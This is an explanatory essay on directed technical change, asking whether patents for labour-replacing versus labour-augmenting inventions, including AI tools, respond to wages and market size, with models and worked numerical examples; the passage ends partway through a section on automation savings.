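# Do Automation and Augmentation Patents Follow the Incentive to Save Labour Costs?

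## The question and the terms it needs

Directed technical change is the economic theory that profit incentives determine the direction of technological change. Firms put research money where they expect the best return, so the price of labour and the number of workers who could use an invention both affect which inventions appear. Simpler growth models instead assume that technical progress raises the productivity of workers and machines alike. Economists often test the theory on patents, which carry dates and describe inventions in enough detail to sort them. In much of this work, they examine whether firms invent more labour-replacing machines and software when labour costs more. A newer dispute is over whether developers of artificial intelligence already lean too far towards replacing people.

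Aircraft maintenance illustrates the choice between automation and augmentation in a single product. The United States had 161,000 aircraft and avionics mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. In the essay *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine two rival AI tools for this trade. One, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified person through the inspection and repair. Its developers hope eventually to replace that person with a robot. The other, the AMT Assistant, works with a trained mechanic, who uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay. The software asks follow-up questions, recommends tests and fills in the compliance paperwork, and the mechanic can take on rarer and harder faults than before.

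The two tools could share most of their hardware and code, and both would help an airline keep its planes flying at lower cost. Why would a firm develop one and not the other?

The answer depends partly on the wage bill, which for those 161,000 mechanics is roughly $12.7 billion a year at the median salary. The Automator lets airlines hire lower-paid people, so its developer can charge for some of the saving. If mechanics' pay rises, the Automator becomes more valuable. Airlines would buy the Assistant for better and faster repairs, so its sales depend on how many mechanics there are to use it and how much airlines will pay for what those mechanics produce. For inventions that work alongside a particular kind of labour, *Directed Technical Change* separates these two considerations into a price effect, which favours inventing for scarce factors of production, and a market-size effect, which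 favours inventing for abundant ones. The developer also has to consider which tool is easier to build, and that matters a good deal for what patent counts can show.

### Patents and the two kinds of invention

An innovation is a new or improved product or process that someone puts to use. A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A government office grants it for a limited period, and in return the inventor publishes how the invention works. Innovations and patents overlap only partly, because firms keep some innovations secret and never use some of the inventions they patent.

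Patents are valid only in the territory of the office that grants them. A robot maker who wants protection in Germany, Japan and the United States therefore needs three patents, and a researcher who counted each one would count the same invention three times. To avoid this, researchers can count patent families, which group all the applications, in any country, that protect the same invention. Patent offices also give each application one or more codes from the International Patent Classification (IPC) or the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC) to mark its technical field. Code B25J, for instance, covers manipulators, including industrial robots. These codes help researchers find robot patents, but they are much less useful for distinguishing the two aircraft tools. The tools differ in what happens to the mechanic, but a code describes the technology, so both might well have the same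 codes.

Researchers need to define automation and augmentation in terms of work. An automation innovation is an invention that lets machines or software do tasks workers did before. An augmentation innovation extends what workers in an occupation can produce, or creates new tasks for them. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) apply a version of this distinction to US patents issued between 1920 and 2018. They treat automation as substituting for an occupation's labour inputs, and augmentation as raising the "capabilities, quality, variety, or utility" of its outputs. They compare the text of each patent with descriptions of what workers do and, separately, of what occupations produce. They count a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing apparatus as automation for mail and paper handlers, and a 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails as augmentation for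 personal appearance workers, a group that includes nail technicians.

The same procedure also links a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat to laundry and dry-cleaning workers as automation. The coat needs less pressing, but no machine takes over that work. Automation patents therefore include some inventions that make a task unnecessary, as well as those that hand it to a machine. A patent can also be both automation and augmentation, possibly for different occupations, and a great many inventions are neither.

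The labels seem to reflect a real difference between the two kinds of patent. Autor and colleagues found that employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation patents and shrank in those exposed to automation patents, even though both kinds tend to cluster in the same occupations. For better evidence of causation, they used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patenting, and still found opposite effects on employment.

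### "Labour-augmenting" means something else

Augmentation in the sense above is easy to confuse with what growth theorists call "labour-augmenting" technology. They write an economy's output as a function of capital and labour, each multiplied by a technology term: Y = F(A<sub>K</sub>K, A<sub>L</sub>L). Technology is labour-augmenting if it raises A<sub>L</sub>, which has the same effect on output as adding workers. The definition does not involve new tasks or skills.

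More output per hour does not always mean higher pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) show in *Modeling Automation* that when labour-augmenting technology, A<sub>L</sub>, rises by one per cent, the wage changes by 1 − s/ε per cent. Here s is capital's share of national income and ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour when their relative price changes. If s is 0.35 and ε is 0.7, both within the usual range of estimates, the wage rises by 0.5 per cent. If ε is 0.25 instead, the wage falls by 0.4 per cent, because more productive workers need more machines to work with, and without those machines there is a surplus of labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo regard an elasticity that low as unrealistic. But even when ε is 0.7, labour's share of income falls slightly as the wage rises.

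Acemoglu (2016) notes in the lecture slides *14.452 Economic Growth* that technology that augments a factor can be biased against it. This happens when the elasticity of substitution between two factors is below one, because improving one factor then raises demand for the other by more than it raises demand for the improved factor.

Acemoglu and Restrepo model automation as an expansion of the set of tasks that machines can do. In their model, automation always reduces labour's share, whatever the elasticity, and may also reduce the wage.

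In their 2026 essay, Acemoglu and colleagues use "labour-augmenting" more narrowly, for tools that make workers better at tasks they already do, such as an electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool. They consider the effect on workers ambiguous, because electricians who wire faster may also drive down the price of wiring. Of their five categories of technology, they count only the one that creates new tasks as unambiguously "pro-worker", and their example is the fibre-optic networks that electricians had to learn to install. An augmentation patent, as Autor and colleagues use the term, could be of either kind, so a count of augmentation patents is not a count of pro-worker inventions.

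Some economists doubt that one can label a technology this way. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that a tool's effect on labour depends on the economy around it. Fertiliser automates no farm task, yet it reduced the demand for farm workers because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job, yet teller employment grew for a time because banks opened more branches. This is a good objection to the term "pro-worker", which builds the effect on workers into the definition. It is a weaker objection to "automation" and "augmentation" as descriptions of what an invention does, so long as nobody infers job losses or gains from the label alone. The averages in *New Frontiers* suggest that the labels predict employment over many occupations and decades, but these averages cannot show how a particular tool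 affects employment.

### The claim that AI leans towards replacement

The worry about AI grew out of a broader argument about American technology. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry data to explain why US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They attributed the slowdown to faster displacement of labour by automation, especially in manufacturing, slower creation of new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth. They did not study AI in particular, and they inferred the direction of technology from its apparent effects on industries rather than by observing what inventors were working on.

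The AI version dates from March of the same year. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The wrong kind of AI?*, a working paper that a journal published in 2020, wrote that the "current tendency" was to develop AI for further automation. They suggested that this might mean missing out on a "right" kind that would create work for people, such as software that diagnoses each pupil's difficulties and so makes more teachers useful. Somers, in *Are we encouraging the wrong AI?*, an MIT Sloan summary of the paper, quotes their admission that "we currently lack definitive evidence" of resources going to the wrong kind. They argued instead that there was no compelling reason to expect the market to strike an efficient balance. That argument is a reason to look for evidence, but it does not establish whether the market produces too much automation or too little, or by how much.

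Seven years later, the claim was firmer but the measurement had hardly improved. Acemoglu and colleagues maintain that much of the money and effort behind workplace AI goes into tools that are not pro-worker. They also concede that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on anecdotal evidence that much current effort goes into task automation and artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could match or exceed people at most work. The wording varies between versions. In the abstract of the Brookings essay, market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, while in the working paper that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) issued under the same title, they "may lead to underinvestment". According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), Acemoglu repeated the argument in October 2026, this time partly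 blaming the business models of large technology companies.

In the 2026 version, "not pro-worker" covers far more than automation, and any test has to account for this. Under the essay's scheme, it includes the cable stripper, better machines for tasks already automated, and tools that let less expert workers do an expert's job. All AI investment could therefore fall outside the pro-worker category even if only a modest part of it replaced anybody. Patents can provide evidence only on the narrower claim that AI invention leans towards replacing tasks.

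### Level, response and excess

Even the narrower claim runs together three questions that need different evidence.

The level is the share of patents that automate, and it depends heavily on which patents are in the denominator. Suppose that of 100 patents, 20 only automate, 20 only augment, 10 do both and 50 do neither. Automation patents are then 30 per cent of the total, 60 per cent of those with any bearing on work, and equal in number to augmentation patents. Some studies never measure augmentation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one that sorted patents from 1976 to 2014 into automation-related and everything else, which put chemical compounds in the same category as tools for mechanics. Autor and colleagues measure both automation and augmentation, but warn that their exposure scores lack the cardinality for definitive conclusions about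 the changing strength of the two effects. The scores are better for ranking occupations than for measuring the size of differences.

The response is how far the mix of patents changes when labour costs change. Economists summarise it with the wage elasticity of automation patenting, which is the percentage change in automation patents that follows a one per cent change in wages. If the elasticity is two, a five per cent pay rise leads to roughly ten per cent more automation patents. Measuring a change in direction also requires comparing automation patents with other patents, because a pay rise that increased every kind of patenting by ten per cent would leave the mix unchanged. The change in wages must also have a cause other than the technology, because technology itself affects wages. For example, an airline that automates some of its mechanics' work may pay them less.

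The theory of directed technical change predicts how invention responds to incentives, so a high share of automation patents, taken alone, neither confirms nor refutes it. In Acemoglu's model of skilled and unskilled labour, the long-run ratio of the two kinds of technology depends on how many workers of each type there are and how productive research is in each direction. With an elasticity of substitution of two and unchanged labour supplies, if research money yields twice as many inventions of one kind, the ratio of that kind to the other ends up four times what it would be if research were equally productive in both directions. The same reasoning applies to automation. Suppose that 60 per cent of patents in one industry are for automation, year after year, while wages there rise and fall. In another industry, the share rises from 10 to 15 per cent after a minimum-wage increase that had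 nothing to do with technology. The second industry offers some support for the theory. The first industry's high share offers none, because automation may just be easier to invent there, and the lack of response to changing wages would count mildly against the theory.

Judging whether the share is excessive requires a benchmark for what would be best for society, which patents don't contain. Acemoglu and Restrepo say firms could automate too much if capital is subsidised or if the wage differs from the social opportunity cost of labour, which is the value of what the worker would otherwise do. Suppose an airline can replace a mechanic who earns $79,000 a year with a machine that costs $70,000 a year, and the mechanic's next-best job would produce $60,000 of value a year. The airline saves $9,000 a year by buying the machine, but society loses $10,000 because it spends $70,000 to free up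 labour worth $60,000. The airline responds to the wage as the theory predicts, and this causes a loss because the wage is higher than the social opportunity cost of labour.

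## How factor prices and market size direct innovation in the theory

The British economist John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of the factors of production was "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". He meant invention that uses less of whichever factor has become relatively expensive, and he thought this explained why so many inventions save labour.

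When mechanics' pay rises, an airline may buy more of the diagnostic equipment already on sale. Economists call this factor substitution, a move from one known technique to another. Hicks meant that expensive labour would also prompt people to invent new equipment. He later described a sequence in which an independent invention sets off an expansion, labour runs short, wages rise, and a second generation of labour-saving inventions keeps the expansion going. But as Thirtle and Ruttan (1986) recount in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*, a survey of the early literature, Hicks conceded that he had not made clear whether this second generation was new technology or just more substitution.

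### Why would a firm care which cost it cuts?

The economist W. E. G. Salter challenged the idea in the 1960s. A competitive firm hires each factor until the last unit adds as much to revenue as it costs. Every factor is then equally expensive relative to the revenue its last unit adds, so inventors have no reason to focus on saving one rather than another. When wages rise, Salter wrote, "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome", whether it saves labour or capital.

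Suppose a firm spends $60 on labour and $40 on machines out of every $100 of costs. One invention would cut the labour it needs by 10 per cent, and another would cut the machines it needs by 15 per cent. Each saves $6, so the firm has no reason to prefer the labour-saving one. If wages then rise by 10 per cent, the first invention saves $6.60 and the second still saves $6, which seems to support Hicks. Over time, though, the firm will also substitute machines for labour. If wages double and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, labour's share of costs rises from 60 to 68 per cent, and the labour-saving invention clearly saves more. If the elasticity is 2, labour's share falls to 43 per cent and the machine-saving invention saves more. So Salter was right that a high wage is not enough to make labour-saving invention attractive. The incentive depends on the size of the labour bill after the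 firm has adjusted, and on how much of that bill an invention could save.

Thirtle and Ruttan consider Salter's rejection of induced innovation a matter of semantics. Salter counted every design that engineers could produce from existing scientific knowledge as a technique the firm already had, so designing a new machine counted as substitution rather than innovation. This dispute matters little for patent studies, because patent offices grant patents for sufficiently new designs even when the science behind them is old.

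Other economists tried to defend the mechanism. William Fellner argued that even a competitive firm will learn to save a factor if it expects that factor to stay scarce. Syed Ahmad drew a curve of the techniques a firm could develop with a fixed research effort, each using a different mix of factors. In his model, relative factor prices determine which one the firm develops. Yujiro Hayami and Ruttan applied this to farming. Where land is cheap relative to labour, inventors move from the reaper to the combine harvester, which lets one worker handle more land. Breeders develop seed varieties that yield more when fertilised if fertiliser becomes cheap relative to land.

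In Thirtle and Ruttan's summary, Hans Binswanger later worked out that a profit-maximising research programme would respond to the present value of expected spending on a factor, and to the cost and productivity of research into saving that factor. A temporary pay rise should therefore have little effect on an invention that will take years to develop and years more to pay off.

### Kennedy's frontier

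In 1964 Charles Kennedy proposed a model that does not rely on changes in relative prices. Its central device is the innovation possibility frontier, a trade-off between two rates of progress. With a given research effort, firms can raise the productivity of labour by b per cent a year and the productivity of capital by a per cent, and more of one means less of the other. Unit costs then fall at a rate of

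(labour's cost share × b) + (capital's cost share × a),

and firms choose the point on the frontier where costs fall fastest.

Suppose the frontier is a² + b² = 25. With cost shares of 60 per cent for labour and 40 per cent for capital, firms choose about 4.2 per cent for labour and 2.8 per cent for capital. When labour's share is 68 per cent, they choose 4.5 and 2.1. When it is 43 per cent, they choose 3 and 4. Doubling the wage thus moves research towards labour if the elasticity is 0.5 and away from labour if it is 2, as in the reply to Salter. Progress on labour here means labour-augmenting technology in the growth theorists' sense, not automation. Faster progress of this kind makes labour effectively more plentiful. When the elasticity is below one, this lowers labour's cost share and turns research back towards capital. Kennedy hoped this self-correction would explain why the shares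 of labour and capital in national income stay roughly constant.

Thirtle and Ruttan report several criticisms of Kennedy's theory. It replaced unexplained technical progress with an unexplained frontier, along which inventions seemed to cost nothing. It also required the frontier to stay fixed however much progress firms had already made in one direction, and Binswanger concluded that no real research process works like that. Jon Elster objected that the theory had maximisation without a maximiser, since it never explained how an entrepreneur would find the frontier, let alone the best point on it.

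In *Localized and Biased Technologies*, Acemoglu (2014) traces the problem to increasing returns. In the models of the 1960s, output depends on each factor multiplied by its technology. If a firm doubles its labour, its capital and both technologies, its output quadruples. A competitive firm that could choose all of these at once would have no best size, and if it paid every factor its marginal product, it would have no revenue left to pay for research. Kennedy and his successors avoided this by assuming that firms maximise the current rate of cost reduction instead of profit, which is hard to justify. Growth theorists found a better solution around 1990, when they began to model inventors as monopolists who sell to competitive users.

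### The profit from inventing for each factor

*Directed Technical Change* uses that solution in a model with two factors, L and Z, each of which works with its own machines. In the aircraft example, Z could stand for certified mechanics and L for uncertified workers. The AMT Assistant is then a machine for Z, and the Automator is a machine for L as long as it still needs a person to wear the hard hat.

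Uncertified workers and their machines produce one good, and mechanics and theirs produce another. If there are N<sub>L</sub> types of machine for uncertified workers, and firms use the quantity x of each, output of the first good is

Y<sub>L</sub> = N<sub>L</sub> × x<sup>1−β</sup> × L<sup>β</sup> / (1 − β),

where β, a number between zero and one, is the workers' share of the revenue. N<sub>L</sub> is the technology of this sector, and inventors raise it by adding new types of machine. The other good has the same formula with Z and N<sub>Z</sub>.

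Firms rent machines of each type until the added revenue from one more machine equals its rent. If the good sells for p<sub>L</sub> and a machine rents for χ, firms rent (p<sub>L</sub>/χ)<sup>1/β</sup> × L machines of each type, where L is the number of workers who can use them. Demand for each type of machine is therefore proportional to L and rises with the price of the good.

The inventor holds a patent and charges a fixed mark-up over the cost of making the machine. If one measures machines in units that cost 1 − β to make and rent for 1, the inventor's profit per period is

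π<sub>L</sub> = β × p<sub>L</sub><sup>1/β</sup> × L.

Dividing the profit from a machine for mechanics by the profit from a machine for uncertified workers gives the central equation of the theory:

π<sub>Z</sub>/π<sub>L</sub> = (p<sub>Z</sub>/p<sub>L</sub>)<sup>1/β</sup> × (Z/L).

The first term is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. If β is 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in the relative price of mechanics' work makes inventing for mechanics 21 per cent more profitable by comparison. A 10 per cent rise in the relative number of mechanics, with prices unchanged, makes it 10 per cent more profitable.

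Prices don't stay unchanged, though. More mechanics do more repairs, and the price of a repair falls. Buyers' demand for the two goods makes the price term equal to a constant times (N<sub>Z</sub>Z/N<sub>L</sub>L)<sup>−1/σ</sup>, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two factors. The relative profit is then

π<sub>Z</sub>/π<sub>L</sub> = constant × (N<sub>Z</sub>/N<sub>L</sub>)<sup>−1/σ</sup> × (Z/L)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>.

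When σ is above one, buyers readily switch between the two goods, so the price of mechanics' work falls only a little as their number grows. The larger market outweighs the fall in price, and inventing for mechanics becomes relatively more profitable. When σ is below one, the price falls so far that inventing for mechanics becomes relatively less profitable, even though there are more of them. When σ is exactly one, the two effects cancel out.

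The last step is to let research money move. Each new type of machine for mechanics lowers the relative profit from the next, which is why N<sub>Z</sub>/N<sub>L</sub> has a negative exponent. Investors keep shifting money until a dollar of research earns the same in both directions. In the long run, therefore,

N<sub>Z</sub>/N<sub>L</sub> = constant × (Z/L)<sup>σ−1</sup>.

The constant contains buyers' tastes and the relative productivity of research, which can make one kind of technology dominant whatever the factor supplies. Relative wages equal the price term times relative technology, so they settle at

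w<sub>Z</sub>/w<sub>L</sub> = constant × (Z/L)<sup>σ−2</sup>.

### What happens when the relative supply doubles

Suppose the number of mechanics doubles relative to the number of uncertified workers. The table shows each ratio, with mechanics in the numerator, as a multiple of its old value for several values of σ.

| σ | Relative profit from inventing, before technology changes | Relative technology in the long run | Relative wage if technology never changed | Relative wage in the long run |
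|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.52 | 2.83 | 0.76 | 1.41 |

With σ at 2.5, inventing for mechanics at first becomes 52 per cent more profitable relative to inventing for the other workers. Research money shifts towards mechanics until their relative technology is 2.83 times what it was. Their relative wage first drops to 0.76 of its old level, because there are more of them, and then climbs to 1.41 times its old level as their new tools arrive. In a textbook labour market with fixed technology, workers who became more plentiful could not end up better paid relative to the rest.

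With σ at 0.5, the relative profit from inventing for mechanics halves at once. Inventors turn to machines for uncertified workers, and mechanics' relative technology falls to 0.71. Their relative wage falls to 0.35 of its original level. With unchanged technology, it would have fallen to 0.25. The fall is smaller because the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, so better machines for uncertified workers increase the demand for mechanics.

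In every row except σ = 1, the plentiful factor earns a higher long-run wage than it would have if technology had not changed. Acemoglu reports a much more general version of this result, in which technology shifts demand away from any factor that becomes scarcer. σ determines whether inventors cause this shift by neglecting the scarce factor's machines or by improving them.

These exponents come from a version of the model in which past success in one direction does not make further research in that direction easier. Acemoglu also sets out a version in which it does, with a parameter, δ, for the strength of this effect. In that version, the relative wage rises with relative supply when σ exceeds 2 − δ. The size of the response also changes a lot, so the table is more reliable for signs than for magnitudes. With σ at 2.5 and δ at 0.2, doubling the relative supply raises relative technology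 eightfold instead of 2.83 times. With the same σ and δ at 0.4, the formula breaks down because an early lead in either direction reinforces itself.

### When scarce labour encourages invention

Every machine in the 2002 model has a worker using it, so no invention in the model takes over a worker's task entirely. The model also explains the ratio of two technologies, whereas Hicks claimed that expensive labour leads to more invention of a particular kind. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) uses a more general model that covers both points.

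Historical evidence seems to support Hicks. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because labour was scarcer in America. Robert Allen later made a similar case for eighteenth-century Britain. The spinning jenny and the water frame spread quickly there but much more slowly in France and India, where wages were lower and the machines saved less money. Yet most standard growth models imply that scarce labour discourages new technology, because it means fewer workers to use the technology and lower profits for the firms that would buy it.

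The 2010 theorem shows when each side is right. Output depends on labour L, on other factors, and on a level of technology θ, through a function G. Reaching θ costs the inventor C(θ). The inventor, again a monopolist, improves the technology until the gain from a little more θ equals its cost. Differentiating that condition shows how the chosen technology responds to the supply of labour:

dθ/dL = G<sub>Lθ</sub> / (C″ − G<sub>θθ</sub>).

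The denominator is positive whenever the inventor has an optimal level of technology to choose, so the sign depends on G<sub>Lθ</sub>. This term measures how a slight improvement in technology changes labour's marginal product, which is the output that one more worker adds. Acemoglu calls technology strongly labour saving if improving it lowers labour's marginal product, in which case scarcer labour leads to more of it. He calls technology strongly labour complementary if improving it raises labour's marginal product, in which case scarcer labour leads to less of it.

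The same term also measures how much an extra worker raises or lowers the value of better technology, which makes the result intuitive. If a factory can easily find welders, a robot welder is worth less to it and a better welding torch is worth more.

One of the paper's examples illustrates this with a technology that moves tasks from labour to capital. Without a minimum wage, the wage is 4, employment is 1/64 (in arbitrary units) and the level of the technology, θ, is 0.75. A minimum wage of 5 reduces employment to 1/125 and raises θ to 0.8. The 25 per cent wage increase therefore produces about 7 per cent more of the labour-saving technology and reduces employment by 49 per cent. Had θ stayed at 0.75, employment would have fallen by only 28 per cent. Total output may rise or fall in this example, depending on how far the inventor's monopoly had initially held technology back, so a positive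 response of invention to wages is not a reason to welcome the wage increase.

Strongly labour-saving technology cannot occur with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which is widely used in macroeconomics, because every improvement there raises labour's marginal product. Technology that augments capital can be labour saving only if labour and capital together run into diminishing returns, for instance because land is fixed, and are also very easy to substitute for each other. If doubling both raises output by 62 per cent, the elasticity of substitution has to exceed 3.3. With constant returns, labour-augmenting technology is labour saving only when the elasticity is below capital's share of income, the same unusual case in which it lowers wages.

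Machines that replace labour are the main exception. Acemoglu finds that they naturally tend to be strongly labour saving, and in a version of the model with a fixed third factor they always are. Without that factor, whether they are depends on labour's share of income and the cost of extending automation.

In the paper's dynamic model, wages can keep growing even though each new step in mechanisation replaces labour when firms take it. Each step lowers labour's marginal product at the time but adds to a stock of knowledge that makes everything more productive later. Much of the technical progress of the past two centuries could therefore have been labour saving, even though wages rose enormously.

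### Predictions for patents

If automation patents lower the marginal product of the workers whose tasks they take over, and augmentation patents raise the marginal product of the workers they help, the theorem predicts the direction in which each kind of patent responds to a change. The table shows these predictions for a group of workers, such as welders, under four changes that originate outside the technology.

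| Change | Automation patents | Augmentation patents | Automation's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum wage raises welders' pay | Up | Down | Up |
| More welders arrive and their pay falls | Down | Up | Down |
| Customers want more welded goods, which raises welders' pay | Up | Up | Unclear |
| Pay rises for the engineers who run welding robots | Down | Little direct effect | Down |

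The first two rows follow directly from the theorem. The third covers the case where demand for the product pushes up pay. Both kinds of invention then become more profitable, so a positive correlation between wages and automation patents is not evidence that innovation has changed direction. The fourth row applies the theorem separately to skilled and unskilled labour, as Acemoglu suggests. Automation may replace one group and require the other, so an average wage across both could hide two opposite responses.

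The theory makes a weaker prediction for augmentation patents than for automation patents. An invention that helps welders produce more can still lower the value of an extra welder if customers have little use for more welded goods. The prediction also depends on whether invention is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose capital's share of income is 0.35, σ is 0.7, and labour becomes 10 per cent scarcer. With constant returns, the payoff to labour-augmenting technology falls by about 5 per cent and the payoff to capital-augmenting technology falls by about 9 per cent. Labour-augmenting invention then declines in absolute terms, as in the 2010 paper, but rises relative to capital-augmenting invention, as in the 2002 model. Two researchers using the same data could therefore find opposite signs if one counts augmentation patents alone and the other divides them by another group of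 patents.

In a version of the model with many sectors, Acemoglu shows that the same labour shortage speeds up invention in sectors where technology is labour saving and slows it down where technology complements labour. The average response across an economy could therefore be small even if some industries respond strongly.

The signs in the table depend on these assumptions:

- Inventors pursue profit and can collect it from the users of their inventions, through patents or some other form of market power.
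- The wage change comes from outside, and inventors expect it to last long enough to affect their returns.
- It affects places where inventors can sell. Acemoglu describes a model in which poor countries copy machines without paying for them, so inventors in rich countries design only for the workforce at home.
- Research can change direction at a reasonable cost. If the cost of further automation climbs steeply, C″ is large and patents will barely respond, even though the incentive has the predicted sign. If past success makes further research in the same direction much easier, inventors may stay on their old path.
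- The change in wages does not coincide with a scientific advance that makes one kind of invention easier.
- Employers hire fewer workers when pay rises, even after technology has adjusted. Only then does a minimum wage act like a shortage of labour. The assumption fails if technology responds so strongly that wages rise with the number of workers, as relative wages do in the 2002 model when σ is above two.
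- The supply of other factors stays fixed. If capital can expand freely, the theorem still holds, but one has to judge whether a technology saves labour with the price of capital held constant instead of its quantity.

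## When it pays to automate a task and when to create a new one

A robot that welds seams takes over one part of a welder's job and leaves the welder other parts, such as clamping the plates and checking for cracks. The models in the previous section mostly treat labour as a single input. They show whether scarce labour encourages labour-saving technology, but not which tasks inventors will automate, or when inventors would earn more by creating new tasks. Economists study this choice by modelling production as a range of tasks, each of which people or machines can do.

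In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Joseph Zeira set out an early model of when it pays to automate. In the model, a firm can switch to a technique that needs less labour and more capital, but this pays only if wages are high enough to justify the cost of the machines. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) added inventors who respond to profit and can either automate an existing task or create a new one for people.

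### The line between people and machines

The model ranks tasks by how well people do them compared with machines. Tasks run from N − 1, where people have the least advantage, to N, where they have the most. The range always has a length of one, so when an inventor adds a new task at the top, the task at the bottom becomes obsolete.

A person doing task i produces γ(i) units an hour, and γ rises along the range of tasks. At an hourly wage of W, a unit costs W/γ(i) to produce with labour and R to produce with a machine. If the wage is $30 and the machine cost is $12 a unit, machines are cheaper for every task in which a person produces fewer than 2.5 units an hour. If the wage rises to $36, the cut-off rises to 3 units.

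Cost and available technology both limit automation. Machines do every task up to the last one that inventors have worked out how to automate or the last one for which a machine is cheaper than a worker, whichever comes first.

A wage rise affects patenting differently under the two limits. If no one has invented a suitable machine, a wage rise does not change how tasks are divided between workers and machines today, but it makes the next automation patent more valuable. If suitable machines exist but cost too much, a wage rise leads only to factor substitution, as firms replace workers with machines already on sale. A study of robot purchases can't separate the two responses.

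A single dividing line between tasks for machines and tasks for people is also a simplification. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, show that machines may take over tasks of medium complexity while people keep both the simplest and the hardest ones. This happens when low-skilled workers are cheap and machines are expensive to use for simple tasks. For example, an office might automate its bookkeeping and still employ a cleaner. Minimum wages make this pattern less likely, so they may affect which tasks firms automate as well as how many.

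The choice between automating a task and creating one also leaves out tools that make people better at tasks they keep. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents two task models of such AI tools. In the first, the tools help only people with the expertise to use them, and as AI improves, that expertise becomes useful in more tasks. In the second, the tools change which tasks workers can do with the skills they have. Both models start from an improvement in AI and trace its effects on productivity and inequality. They do not explain why a developer would build such a tool instead of one that automates a task.

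### Can automation discourage more automation?

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the payoff to automating a task depends on how much more it costs to use people than machines. A new task for people replaces an old one that machines were doing, so its payoff depends on how much more it costs to use machines than people. The more labour costs relative to machines, the more profitable it is to automate tasks rather than create new ones.

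This could make automation self-correcting. In *The Race between man and machine* (2018), a research brief for general readers, Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that automation tends to raise productivity more than wages. Labour then becomes cheaper relative to what it can produce, which gives inventors more reason to create new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a powerful force towards balanced growth but warn that there is "no guarantee" it is powerful enough.

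How strong the correction is depends partly on what happens to wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2026, give a formula for a group of workers when machines are available at a constant cost. In the simplest case, where groups can't do each other's tasks and the labour market is competitive, it is

percentage change in wage = (percentage change in output − percentage of the group's tasks automated) / λ,

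where λ measures how easily production can substitute one task for another. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume it is below one.

Suppose clerks and nurses earn the same total pay, and new machines take over 5 per cent of the clerks' tasks at 20 per cent lower cost. If λ is 0.5, output (including what goes into making the machines) rises by 2.75 per cent. Clerks' wages fall by 4.5 per cent and nurses' wages rise by 5.5 per cent, so the average wage rises by 0.5 per cent. These changes make it less attractive to automate another clerical task and more attractive to automate a nursing task.

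In this version, the correction steers inventors away from automating more tasks done by the workers they have just displaced, but not necessarily away from automation in general. The correction is even weaker if clerks can retrain as nurses, because competition then spreads the wage loss over both groups and clerks' wages fall by less.

The correction can also fail for other reasons. A minimum wage or a union contract may stop pay from falling. Machine costs may fall as quickly as wages, so that automating a task still saves as much as before. And if machines eventually become cheaper than people even in the newest tasks, creating another task for people earns nothing, which removes the incentive that was supposed to restore balance.

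Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *The Rise of the Machines*, study the same feedback in a growing economy. Inventors in their model either replace low-skilled workers with machines or create new products. In an earlier version of the paper, low-skilled wages are low at first, so there is little automation and labour's share of income is constant. Low-skilled wages then rise and encourage automation, which slows or even reverses their growth.

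In the 2022 version, automation makes up a growing share of all innovation over time because low-skill wages rise. A growing share of automation patents could therefore be a normal result of economic growth, without any change in taxes or in what inventors prefer to work on. The calibrated model reproduces the paths of US productivity, labour's share of income and the skill premium (the extra pay skilled workers earn), which makes this explanation plausible. But a model in which scientific advances happened to make automation easier might reproduce them too, so the fit does not test whether inventors respond to wages.

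### How much a wage rise adds to the saving

An example with invented figures shows how sensitive the incentive can be. A task employs 100,000 workers at $40,000 a year each. Building and running a machine to do it costs $28,000 a year for each worker replaced, before any fee to the inventor. Automating the task would save employers $12,000 a year per worker, or $1.2 billion a year in total, which is the most the inventor could charge.

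Wages then rise by 10 per cent, to $44,000. The saving per worker rises to $16,000 and the total saving to $1.6 billion, which makes the invention 33 per cent more valuable.

The general rule follows from writing the saving as S = L(w − r), where L is the number of workers, w the wage and r the machine cost per worker replaced. An extra dollar on the wage adds L dollars to the saving. The elasticity of the saving with respect to the wage is therefore

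(dS/dw) × (w/S) = L × w / [L(w − r)] = w/(w − r).

In the example this is 40,000/12,000, or 3.3. The table shows how it changes with the cost of the machine.

| Machine cost per worker | Saving at a wage of $40,000 | Saving at a wage of $44,000 | Increase | w/(w − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $39,000 | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | 400% | 40 |
| $36,000 | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | 100% | 10 |
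| $28,000 | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | 33% | 3.3 |
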